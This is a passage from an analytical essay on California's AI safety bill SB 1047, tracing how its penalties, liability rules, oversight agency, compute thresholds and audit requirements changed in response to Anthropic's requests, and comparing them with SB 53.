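Anthropic had described publication and honesty as the areas where the state should be able to act before any harm occurred. The final bill required both but gave the state weaker enforcement powers than Anthropic had requested.

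A developer that never published its protocol would have broken the law, but it would have owed a compute-based penalty only if its failure to publish had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Because a missing document rarely does either, the Attorney General would usually have had to ask a court to order publication and, if Calvin was right about the general rule, show that the missing document threatened irreparable injury. Applying this rule more strictly would have better protected developers from overreach but made the duty to publish harder to enforce.

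The final text banned false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if they violated the state's competition statutes or another state law. The July text already contained this limit. Anthropic had asked for early enforcement against any materially false statement about a protocol. A developer that misled the public in a way no other law covered would have broken the rule under Anthropic's proposal but not under the final text.

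The bill's final text preserved existing legal duties and remedies, so a company that lied about its protocol might still have owed penalties under consumer or competition law. The bill itself added no fine for a lie to the public that caused no harm.

The final text seems to have penalized unpublished and false protocols less than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic never wrote that these violations should lead to fines, but it proposed keeping pre-harm enforcement for them, and it had described pre-harm enforcement as the state suing for large penalties. It would therefore be strange to read its request as one for court orders alone.

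Lawmakers applied a single condition for penalties to nearly all of a developer's duties. They could have followed Anthropic's request more closely by allowing penalties before harm for the triggers it proposed and requiring harm for everything else. The single condition protected developers from fines over vague standards, which was Anthropic's main concern, but it also protected those that had plainly failed to publish or follow a plan. In its August letter, Anthropic praised the bill for requiring companies to be honest about their protocols and did not mention the weaker penalties. The court orders Anthropic criticized were the main way left to enforce that requirement before any harm.

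### Perjury

The July text required a developer to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year afterward. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive had to sign the annual certification under penalty of perjury. It had to cover the critical harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and the steps the signer had taken to verify compliance.

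Perjury generally requires a person to state something they know to be false. An executive who honestly misjudged a model's risks would not have committed perjury, but one who certified full compliance while knowing that staff had skipped a promised test might have. Executives could still have worried about criminal charges because they would have had to certify compliance with an uncertain standard, reasonable assurance.

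Anthropic listed the removal of criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" among its minor changes, arguing only that these provisions were not essential to the bill's main aims. It did not connect the request to the RSP. It also wanted developers to publish their protocols instead of filing documents with a new state office, so under its version executives might have had no official certification to falsify.

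Lawmakers removed the penalty of perjury from the bill, but the final text still required an executive of the same level to sign the document, now called a statement of compliance, and send it to the Attorney General. The statement covered much the same subjects as before. According to Calvin, the amended bill created no new criminal liability, and existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply to the statements.

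Removing the perjury penalty mattered most for personal responsibility. A company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive who risks prosecution has a personal reason to check the staff's work. The final text kept part of this incentive because the signer still had to describe the verification process, and a careless description could later be used as evidence against the company. A knowingly false description might still have been illegal.

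### Deletion and full securing

The July text allowed a court to order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a covered model and any derivatives under the developer's control. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, so deleting every copy of them destroys the model. However, an order could not apply to copies that other people had downloaded and controlled.

Anthropic considered deletion an extreme remedy because it could destroy something that had taken enormous time and resources to create. It instead proposed "full securing", in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and store the remaining copies under a high standard of security consistent with best practices.

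Fully securing a model has a clear advantage over deleting it when a court may be wrong about the danger. The developer could restore the model if later evidence showed it was safe or better safeguards became available. Investigators could also use the remaining copy to find out what went wrong. But someone could steal that copy, and the company would have a financial reason to keep asking for permission to use it again. Deletion removes both risks if no other copies exist.

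The proposal resembled the RSP's plan for a model that had already passed a danger threshold, which was to lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The proposal protected the model more, however, because the RSP kept deletion as a last resort. Anthropic did not cite the RSP's plan in the letter, and instead pointed to the cost of losing a valuable asset.

Lawmakers did not adopt full securing. They removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies but left courts free to grant injunctive relief and any other relief they considered appropriate. A judge might still have ordered deletion, or could have chosen something like full securing instead. The amendment worked against Anthropic's aim in one respect, because it removed the July text's limit allowing deletion only after harm or in the face of an imminent risk. The general rule on irreparable injury would probably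 have prevented a deletion order over a harmless breach, but Anthropic had wanted to rule out complete deletion in all cases.

### The penalties in SB 53

SB 53, which became law a year after the veto, reversed the approach to fines again. The California Legislature allowed penalties against a large developer, whether or not anyone suffers harm, if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
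- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework;
- fails to report a serious safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

This list is much closer to Anthropic's first two triggers than the final text of SB 1047 was. It also covers failures to file incident reports, which Anthropic's list omitted. The law has no separate penalty for creating an imminent catastrophic risk, but a company that creates such a risk may be violating its own framework.

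The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that lawmakers had lowered the maximum from $10 million while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. Ten million dollars was roughly the lowest maximum SB 1047 would have set for a first violation involving a newly trained model.

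Lawmakers also added an exception for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a developer that honestly reports a test result and later finds a flaw in the test, but not one that claims to have run a test it skipped.

For the developer in the earlier example, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 million, or half a percent of its spending on computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this cap with the "steep penalties" in SB 1047. That contrast holds for violations that cause harm, but SB 53 is stricter when a violation is harmless and poses no imminent risk, because SB 1047's final text would have allowed no such penalty.

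A fine of $1 million may still do little to deter a large company. SB 53 reserves these penalties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single maximum fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might damage a company's reputation more than its finances. But a developer facing a costly delay could find it cheaper to skip a promised test and pay the fine.

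## Liability after a catastrophe as the main incentive

Anthropic wanted to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with a "deterrence model". Companies would choose their own precautions, and the prospect of paying for a catastrophe would give them a reason to choose well. In its July letter, Anthropic called its liability rule the core of the proposal. Under that rule, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan was worse than best practices or applicable standards called for and this weakness played a material part in the disaster, even if someone else had also partly caused it.

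Part of this was already law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March version, cited the Civil Code's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. This rule is the basis of negligence, a part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Anthropic said its version of the bill would mostly strengthen and clarify existing tort law. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considered transparency the bill's main addition to current law.

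### The duty and the laptop comparison

Anthropic argued that anyone who trains an AI model has a duty that most manufacturers do not, which is to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures to prevent them. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan and carry out a mass attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But AI systems are intelligent, Anthropic argued, and developers can in principle train them to avoid destructive behavior and to resist people who want to use them for it.

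The argument bases responsibility on control, and some developers have more control than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious ones and close accounts. A company that releases the weights for anyone to download gives up most of this control, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Training is also imperfect, and Anthropic claimed only that it could work "in principle", so a court would still have to decide how much protection a developer could reasonably have achieved.

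An AI model may also be harder to replace than a laptop, a difference Anthropic did not mention. Almost any computer would serve the terrorist equally well, but an advanced model might supply expertise that the terrorist could not get elsewhere. The model's developer would then have a stronger connection to the attack than the laptop's maker.

Opponents thought the bill made developers responsible for too much. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of liability for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use" of a model by others, in a statement that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in June 2024. The Chamber overstated the duty, since the bill dealt with critical harms and required reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. But it was right that a developer could be liable for what someone else did with its model, and Anthropic wanted to keep that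 feature.

### What the deterrence model assumes

Anthropic's case for relying mainly on liability depends on four assumptions:

- Nobody yet knows the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe.
- Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
- The prospect of liability changes what companies do.
- Courts can judge after a catastrophe whether a company's protocol was good enough.

Best practices were not yet established in 2024, and developers knew more than the state about their own models. Legal scholars have long considered such knowledge a reason to prefer liability to regulation. In his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability tends to work better when companies know more than regulators, and that it usually costs less to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation tends to be better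 if companies could not pay for all the harm they cause or might escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that the best policy often combines both.

Developers know the most about catastrophic AI risk, which favors relying on liability. But the harm could exceed their assets and be hard to trace back to them, which favors regulating in advance. In its letter, Anthropic discussed developers' knowledge but not whether a developer could pay for the harm.

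Liability can also discourage a company from using what it knows, because a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence that victims could later use against it. A deterrence model therefore has to include rewards for companies that look for problems, or at least penalties for those that don't.

### Harm larger than a company's assets

Suppose a company worth $20 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its expected loss is only 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million.

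Now suppose a safeguard that costs $500 million would eliminate the risk. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society, which is twice its cost. To the company, if it considers only its liability, the safeguard is worth $200 million, so it would not pay for it. The gap widens if victims might lose in court or if the company underestimates the risk:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Company's expected loss |
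|---|---|
| The company could pay for all the harm | $1 billion |
| It has only $20 billion | $200 million |
| Victims have an even chance of winning in court | $100 million |
| The company believes the risk is 0.1 percent, not 1 percent | $10 million |

Anthropic hoped to appeal to skeptics of catastrophic risk, but a company that considers a catastrophe nearly impossible also considers liability for one nearly impossible. The deterrence model therefore has the least effect on the companies least inclined to take precautions.

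The calculation leaves out some reasons companies would be more careful. Executives usually want their company to survive and may fear bankruptcy more than its expected cost suggests. They also care about their reputations and, presumably, about not killing people. The gap in this example would close if the company were worth $100 billion or more, although a worse catastrophe would reopen it. But once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, liability gives it no further financial reason to limit the damage.

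The bill dealt with one version of this problem, in which a developer puts its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets so that victims can collect little. Under both the July text and the final text, courts could make related companies pay if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The final text added damages to the kinds of recovery this rule protected. The rule could not help if the whole corporate group had too little money.

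### Insurance and punitive damages

Insurance can reduce the gap between what a company might owe and what it can pay. If the law required the company in the example to carry $50 billion of coverage on top of its own $20 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. Adding the $200 million the company already expected to lose would bring its total expected cost to $700 million. It would then save money by buying the $500 million safeguard, if the insurer lowered the premium to reflect the reduced risk.

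Insurance would also make the company's own opinion of the risk less important, because the insurer would set the price. However, insurers usually estimate risks from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. They might also be unwilling to cover $50 billion of damage from a single event.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. The federal Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, requires operators of commercial reactors to carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared pool. But it caps their liability, so the industry is not responsible for all the harm from the worst accidents.

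Neither the July text nor the final text required developers to carry insurance. Anthropic did not ask for such a requirement in July, and it mentioned insurance regulation as a possible stronger incentive only in the August letter.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter, but if a $100 billion judgment would already bankrupt a company, another $200 billion adds no deterrent. In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that a company can afford, if the same kind of failure could have led to a disaster too large for it to pay for. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness, and he also favored mandatory liability insurance.

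Suppose the flaw in the company's model also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident with $100 million of damage. Liability for the catastrophe alone would let the company ignore $800 million of expected harm. A punitive award of $8 billion after the smaller accident would add the missing $800 million of expected liability, because 10 percent of $8 billion is $800 million. The company could pay that award, and it would have a reason to fix the flaw before either event occurred.

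Such an award would be difficult to obtain under current American law. It would be 80 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first and revealing the larger danger, which might not happen before some catastrophes.

SB 1047 did not adopt anything like Weil's proposal. Both versions allowed the Attorney General to seek punitive damages, but only under the Civil Code's ordinary rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A merely careless developer would therefore not have owed them.

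### Proving the cause and judging the protocol

Under Anthropic's proposal, a plaintiff would have to show after a catastrophe that the developer's model contributed to it and that a defect in the developer's plan was part of the reason. Both could be difficult to prove. An attacker might have used several models, search engines and human experts, and might have succeeded without any one of them. Even if the model clearly helped, the company could argue that a better plan would not have stopped it.

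Some duties in the bill would have produced the evidence needed for a lawsuit after a catastrophe. The final text required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, back to the model. It also required developers to keep test results and protocols. A system based on liability still needs some rules like these, which the state can enforce before any harm occurs.

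Courts would then have to judge the quality of the protocol, and they might not do this better than the regulators whose judgment Anthropic doubted, since a judge or jury has less technical expertise than a specialized agency. Anthropic's proposed standard, "best practices or relevant standards", is also hard to apply when best practices are unknown.

A court has the advantage of knowing what went wrong. It can ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented the disaster, while a regulator has to guess which of many possible disasters to prepare for. By the time of a lawsuit, companies would also have had time to learn from one another's published plans. But knowing the outcome can make a danger seem more obvious than it was. A fair court would have to judge the company by what it could have known when it made its decisions. Companies that expect hindsight bias might adopt precautions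 that look good in court but do little for safety.

Some harm is also irreversible. Compensation cannot bring back the dead, and a catastrophe might damage society so badly that no functioning court remained to award it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warning that regulating frontier AI only after concrete harms occurred would almost certainly be too late. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message.

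Anthropic could reply that a liability rule gives companies a reason to take precautions as soon as it becomes law, and that its proposal would also have let the state act against an imminent catastrophic risk. This answers the objection only to the extent that the threat of liability makes companies more careful. If the threat is too weak to prevent ordinary accidents, it can be corrected as cases accumulate and companies see what carelessness costs, but the first case involving a catastrophe may be the one the law was meant to prevent.

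These objections suggest that liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm and a court can trace its cause. It is weakest for the largest catastrophes, which were the main reason for the bill.

### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The July text held protocols to a standard of reasonable assurance. The August amendments replaced that standard with a duty of reasonable care, which fits a liability system better.

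Reasonable assurance concerns how confident people can be that a model will not pose an unreasonable risk, while reasonable care concerns what the developer does. If the best available tests cannot show whether a future model will help people make biological weapons, a developer might run all of them and take every sensible precaution, yet still be unable to give reasonable assurance. It would have broken the July text's rule but could have satisfied the duty of reasonable care.

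Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, gave the similar reason that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. He noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, so courts would have had many earlier decisions to draw on, although none about an AI catastrophe.

The difference may have been smaller in practice. Because the July text did not demand certainty, a court might have interpreted reasonable assurance as requiring little more than reasonable care. Both versions also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful the developer had been. The new wording still left some uncertainty. The Senate Judiciary Committee had observed in April that reasonableness was a common standard in tort law, but that its use in so many parts of the bill could make the bill hard to interpret.

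Anthropic criticized "reasonable assurance" as a standard that the state could enforce before any harm. It used the words "reasonable care" in the liability clause it proposed, under which a court would consider such care after a catastrophe, but it did not ask lawmakers to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The final text made reasonable care a duty from the start and allowed the Attorney General to sue over a breach before anyone was harmed.

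### The four factors and their history

Anthropic asked for a clause stating that, if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of a company's protocol should be a factor in deciding whether it had exercised reasonable care. Section 22606(b) of the final text listed four considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
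3. how the protocol and its implementation measured up against those of other developers whose models were about as powerful;
4. how well and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk that its model would lead to critical harm.

Earlier drafts of the bill already contained most of the idea in Anthropic's request. The March version required the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions, the standard explanations of the law that judges give to jurors, for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model. The California Legislature's draft of April 8, three and a half months before Anthropic sent its letter, listed five factors for the Division to consider when writing them. These included the protocol's rigor and detail, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the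 developer had investigated the risks.

The Legislature's June 5 draft kept the five factors but applied them to lawsuits over violations of the developer's duties under the bill, rather than to lawsuits by injured people. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, could decide whether to adopt the instructions. According to LegiScan's copy of the July text, lawmakers then replaced the five factors with four new ones, two of which closely match parts of the final list.

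| Final text | April and June drafts | July text | Anthropic's requested clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Included | Included | Included |
| Following the protocol | Included | Covered indirectly, through the developer's list of duties | Not included |
| Comparison with other developers | Included | Included | Not included, but its summary referred to best practices |
| Investigation and management of risks | Included | Included, in nearly the same words | Not included |

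In August, lawmakers made the factors part of the proposed law itself. Earlier drafts had used them only as material for jury instructions, which the Judicial Council could reject. Anthropic's letter may have contributed to this change, since it had asked for a clause in the bill. But lawmakers were also abolishing the Division that was supposed to write the instructions, so they had to move the factors to keep them.

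Lawmakers also went beyond the request in ways that Anthropic may not have wanted. The factors applied whenever a court had to decide whether a developer had taken the reasonable care the bill required, so the Attorney General could have used them in a lawsuit before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the quality of a plan to matter only after a catastrophe. The factors did not directly govern lawsuits by victims, who would have sued under ordinary negligence law, but a court in such a case might still have looked to the factors for guidance.

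The factors would have corrected some weaknesses of the deterrence model. If courts consider a developer's investigation and documentation, the developer has a reason to look for dangers instead of avoiding evidence of them. Comparing developers gives courts a benchmark for a protocol when no official standard exists, and could encourage companies to match the best plans in the industry.

Comparing companies with one another works poorly if all of them are careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not having working radios, even though most tugboat owners did not provide them. The words "relevant but not conclusive" would have let a court reach a similar result under SB 1047. They also meant that a developer with a good protocol could still lose.

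### "Materially enabled" and responsibility shared with others

The July text defined critical harm as certain harms "caused or enabled" by a covered model or its derivatives. The final text changed this to "caused or materially enabled". Enabling covers cases where a person commits the harmful act with a model's help. Even trivial help might have counted as enabling without the word "materially", which the bill did not define.

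The final text also counted harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin explained this limit with the case of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer could be responsible if access to its model made a material difference, but not if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Because the list included storage, a company might also have been responsible for harm done with a model stolen from it.

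Another amendment made it harder for developers to avoid responsibility. The July text excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible from other sources, while the final text excluded it only if the information was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a biological weapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person could not assemble the method from them, so the exclusion would not protect the developer.

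These changes fit Anthropic's view that a developer should share liability with a downstream user when the developer's own failure materially contributed to a catastrophe. But neither the request nor the final text specified how a court should divide the damages among a developer, a company that modified its model and a criminal who used it. The April version of the bill had made all defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, so the state could have collected the full amount from any one of them. By June, lawmakers had removed that rule, except for related companies that had structured themselves to avoid liability.

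Both the July and final texts of SB 1047 barred a developer from making customers take on its liability under the bill in return for access to a model. Without this rule, a company could have weakened the deterrent by changing its terms of service.

### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 kept very little of the deterrence model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as a light-touch approach that relied on transparency and did not "prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. The law has no general duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, no list of factors for judging reasonable care, and no provision for damages after a catastrophe.

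SB 53 has wording similar to "materially enabled", defining a catastrophic risk partly as one where a model could "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. But this definition determines which risks a developer must address in its published framework and does not make the developer pay for the harm.

SB 53 included versions of the publication and honesty rules that Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, but not its proposed liability rule. Victims of an AI catastrophe in California would still rely mainly on ordinary tort law, although they could now use a large developer's published framework as evidence of what it had promised.

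## The proposed agency and the bodies that replaced it

When a law demands "reasonable assurance" or "reasonable care" from AI developers, someone has to work out what those words require. The July text gave much of this work to a new office, the Frontier Model Division. Lawmakers dropped the office, as Anthropic had asked, but they moved its main powers to an existing agency and strengthened one of them.

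### What the Division would have done

The Division would have been part of the Government Operations Agency, which also contains California's Department of Technology. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised it. A comparison of LegiScan's copy of the July text with the final text shows what happened to each of the Division's duties:

| Division's duty in the July text | Final text |
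|---|---|
| Issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing critical harm | Government Operations Agency issues guidance every year |
| Issue guidance for auditors | Government Operations Agency issues binding rules |
| Update the computing thresholds for covered models | Government Operations Agency does this |
| Review developers' certifications and publish a summary | Attorney General receives compliance statements, with no duty to review or summarize them |
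| Publish anonymized reports of safety incidents | Attorney General receives the reports, with no duty to publish them |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Dropped |
| Issue guidance on AI emergencies and appoint a committee to advise the governor on them | Dropped |
| Appoint a committee on open-source AI | Dropped |
| Levy fees to cover its costs | Dropped |
| Draft jury instructions | Replaced by four factors in the bill itself |
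| Review its guidance every two years | Replaced by the yearly guidance |
| Publish dollar amounts adjusted for inflation | Dropped, though the amounts still rose with inflation |

The Division could not have sued or fined developers, who would only have had to consider its guidance. But a developer that ignored the guidance would have known that the Division advised the Attorney General on who might be breaking the law. The Division's draft jury instructions would also have had to address how courts should treat its regulations.

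### Whether enforcement required an agency

In the July letter, Anthropic (2024) argued that pre-harm enforcement made the Division necessary. If the state was going to penalize companies for inadequate safety plans, someone had to define what was adequate. Anthropic called this mandate "broad yet vague", because the Division would set standards in a fast-changing technical field with no established best practices. It added that state agencies had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. It also warned that the Division, depending on its opinions or "political agenda", might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. Anthropic reasoned that the Division would have nothing left to do once lawmakers had narrowed pre-harm enforcement.

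The final text is a partial test of this argument. Lawmakers removed the Division from the bill but kept most of the developers' duties, including the protocol, the assessment before release, the yearly statement and the incident reports. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce them all. The state therefore did not need a new agency to impose these duties or sue over them.

Anthropic had a stronger case in saying that somebody would have to interpret the developers' duties. Lawmakers gave some of this work to the Government Operations Agency rather than leaving it all to the courts. The agency's guidance could spell out the duties in more detail, just as the Division's could have, so much of the mandate that Anthropic considered vague had moved from the Division to the agency.

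Several of the Division's other duties had little to do with penalizing inadequate plans. The state would need someone to read incident reports even if it never sued before a catastrophe, and a governor facing an AI emergency might want expert advice under any system of liability. Anthropic proposed keeping incident reports, with a longer deadline, but did not name an office to receive them in the Division's place. Anthropic's third trigger for early enforcement, an imminent catastrophic risk, would also have required someone in government who could recognize such a risk.

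The worry about start-ups had some basis. The Division could not lower the $100 million minimum cost of a covered model, but that minimum applied to a model's original training. From 2027, the Division would have decided how much fine-tuning made a company the developer of a new covered model, and the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. If the Division had chosen a low figure, a start-up adapting another company's model could have taken on all of a developer's duties. The final text added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which, as Calvin pointed out, no agency could change.

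### The case for expertise inside government

The bill's supporters did not trust companies to judge their own safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis of the bill with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that internal governance could not make up for this. On this view, government should build its own expertise because the people who know most about a model also profit from releasing it.

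The committee's own argument for the Division was more practical. Legislators could not know in 2024 what the right computing threshold was, so they needed someone to adjust it later. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Better data and designs might one day make models of that size dangerous, and the threshold would then be too high. Or models at the threshold might turn out to be harmless, and the Division would waste its time on them while much larger models needed attention.

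The committee wanted the Division to revise the bill's fine-tuning threshold as evidence came in. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for its model until another company had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the amount that made a new model a covered one. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training by others. Citing leaked and possibly unreliable figures, it put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. It estimated that fine-tuning could begin to change the behavior of OpenAI's models after about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth as much text.

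Anthropic's point about firsthand experience is fair, but the Division would have received protocols, certifications, audit reports and incident reports from every covered developer, while each company mostly knows its own models. The Division could therefore have noticed when several developers had missed the same danger. Whether it would have done so depends on its staff, and a state office would have had to compete for them with some of the best-paying employers in California.

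The final text left the state with less of this capacity. Calvin said that lawmakers removed the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead", but kept its three most important responsibilities: the thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors. These went to the Government Operations Agency, a general administrative agency with no particular experience of frontier AI and no power to charge fees for the work. If the danger was that officials who did not understand the technology would write bad guidance, giving the job to a less specialized body could have made that more likely.

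### The larger Board

The Board of Frontier Models was supposed to supply some of the missing expertise. The Assembly committee had proposed it in June because the Division would decide which companies the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. The committee wanted several perspectives represented so that the Division would be fair.

In August, lawmakers enlarged the Board from five members to nine. The July text had reserved seats for open-source developers, the AI industry and academia. The final text kept the open-source and industry seats, added experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and gave two seats to academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two members. No regulation or guidance from the Government Operations Agency under this part of the bill could take effect until the Board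 approved it.

The final text also barred members from taking instructions from others or having a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. This would have excluded anyone who owned shares in Anthropic or another covered developer, so the industry's representative would probably have come from a company with no covered models. The rule would have reduced the risk of companies capturing the Board, but made it harder to find members who had built frontier models.

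The Board would have been less protected from politicians. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, and the official or body that appointed a member could remove that member at any time. A governor could therefore have replaced a majority of the Board, though the Senate had to confirm all of the governor's appointments. Anthropic's concern about an agency with a political agenda applied to this arrangement too.

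Anthropic did not mention the Board in its July letter. But when it asked lawmakers to eliminate the Division, it cited the section of the bill that created both bodies, so deleting that whole section would also have removed the Board.

### Thresholds that could only rise

Anthropic wanted to replace the Division's many powers with one, held by the Government Operations Agency. The agency would be able to raise the threshold for covered models as people learned more about the risks of large models, after giving notice and taking public comments. It would not be able to lower the threshold, write safety guidance or make rules for auditors.

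Under the final text, the agency could raise or lower the computing thresholds. The July text required the Division's updates to cover models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harm, but lawmakers changed this to "significant risk" in the final text, which could include more models.

The power to lower the computing threshold was limited because a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. If computing power costs $1 per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, and lowering the threshold adds no models because every smaller run costs too little. At $2, $100 million buys only 5 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could extend the law to models between that size and 10^26. At 50 cents, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to exceed the minimum cost, so lowering the threshold would again have no effect. Since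 computing power tends to get cheaper, the agency's ability to lower the threshold would probably have become less useful over time.

Anthropic's proposal described the threshold as both 10^26 operations and $100 million, which suggests that the agency could have raised the dollar figure too. Neither the July text nor the final text allowed that, apart from adjustments for inflation.

A threshold that can only rise benefits companies, because developers below it can be sure that regulators will not bring them under the law later. But it fits poorly with Anthropic's RSP, which based safeguards on what a model could do. If a model below the threshold proved capable of helping to make biological weapons, the RSP would have called for stronger safeguards, but regulators could not have lowered the threshold to cover the model. The request to remove the Division's power over safety plans followed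 from Anthropic's experience with the RSP, whereas the threshold request looks more like an attempt to limit the number of regulated companies.

Anthropic did not raise the point again in August. It wrote that the thresholds clearly focused the bill on models that took substantial resources to develop, and that they largely exempted smaller companies.

### Audits became stricter

Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked whether a developer was meeting its safety duties, including those in its own protocol. Lawmakers changed the requirement several times in 2024. An early version of the bill had only an optional system for accrediting auditors, and in June the Assembly committee proposed making audits mandatory.

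| | Committee's June proposal | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2028 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Requirement | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | Yearly audit | Yearly audit |
| Rules for auditors | State accreditation standards | Best practices and non-binding guidance | Best practices and binding state rules |
| Who receives the result | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions |

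The most important change came before Anthropic wrote its letter. Under the June proposal, a developer could not have released a model without a certificate, so an auditor could have blocked the release. The July text removed that power. The auditor would report violations and recommend improvements, but the developer could release its model regardless, unless another part of the bill prohibited it.

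Anthropic did not discuss the audits in its July letter or ask lawmakers to remove them, but its other requests would have weakened them. Anthropic proposed three triggers for enforcement before harm occurred, and skipping an audit was not one of them. The state could therefore have acted at that stage only if the developer had promised the audit in its own plan or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Without the Division, there would also have been no official guidance on how to conduct an audit.

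Lawmakers instead brought the start forward by two years and made the rules for auditors binding. Auditors would have access to unredacted documents and could face fines for misconduct. This was one of the few ways the August amendments made the bill stricter.

Binding rules made sense because the developer would choose and pay its auditor, giving the auditor a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest and work under detailed independence rules. The final text directed the Government Operations Agency to write rules to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process.

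The bill required developers to start hiring auditors in 2026 but gave the agency until January 1, 2027, to issue its first rules. The first auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow, and there were few of those for AI safety. The bill also mistakenly told auditors to follow regulations issued under the subdivision on computing thresholds instead of the next one, which dealt with audits, though a court would probably have understood what lawmakers meant.

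### How audits could bring back prescriptive rules

Auditing was the first concern Anthropic listed in its August letter. The company worried that some of the old pre-harm enforcement survived in the "interplay" between the Government Operations Agency and the auditors.

The process it feared might work like this:

1. The agency issues guidance stating that a good protocol includes a particular test. Developers have to consider the guidance but not follow it.
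2. The agency's binding rules tell auditors to compare each protocol with the guidance.
3. An auditor finds that a developer has left out the test and reports that it may have failed to take reasonable care.
4. The developer has to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General, who can ask a court for an order.

The state never directly requires the test, but most companies would run it, even if they thought it was useless, rather than publish a critical report and risk a lawsuit. Anthropic noted that auditors had to measure compliance with every requirement of the bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care. An auditor can check whether a company has published its protocol just by looking for it, but to assess reasonable care, the auditor has to decide how much safety is enough.

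The final text limited this risk in some ways. The binding rules were supposed to govern the auditing process, not the contents of protocols, and the Board had to approve them. Developers did not have to accept an auditor's recommendations. Both the rules and the guidance had to be consistent with guidance from federal standards bodies, which Anthropic recommended to California as a source of expertise in the same letter. But an agency could have argued that an audit is "effective" only if it measures a protocol against good guidance, and the text did not clearly rule this out.

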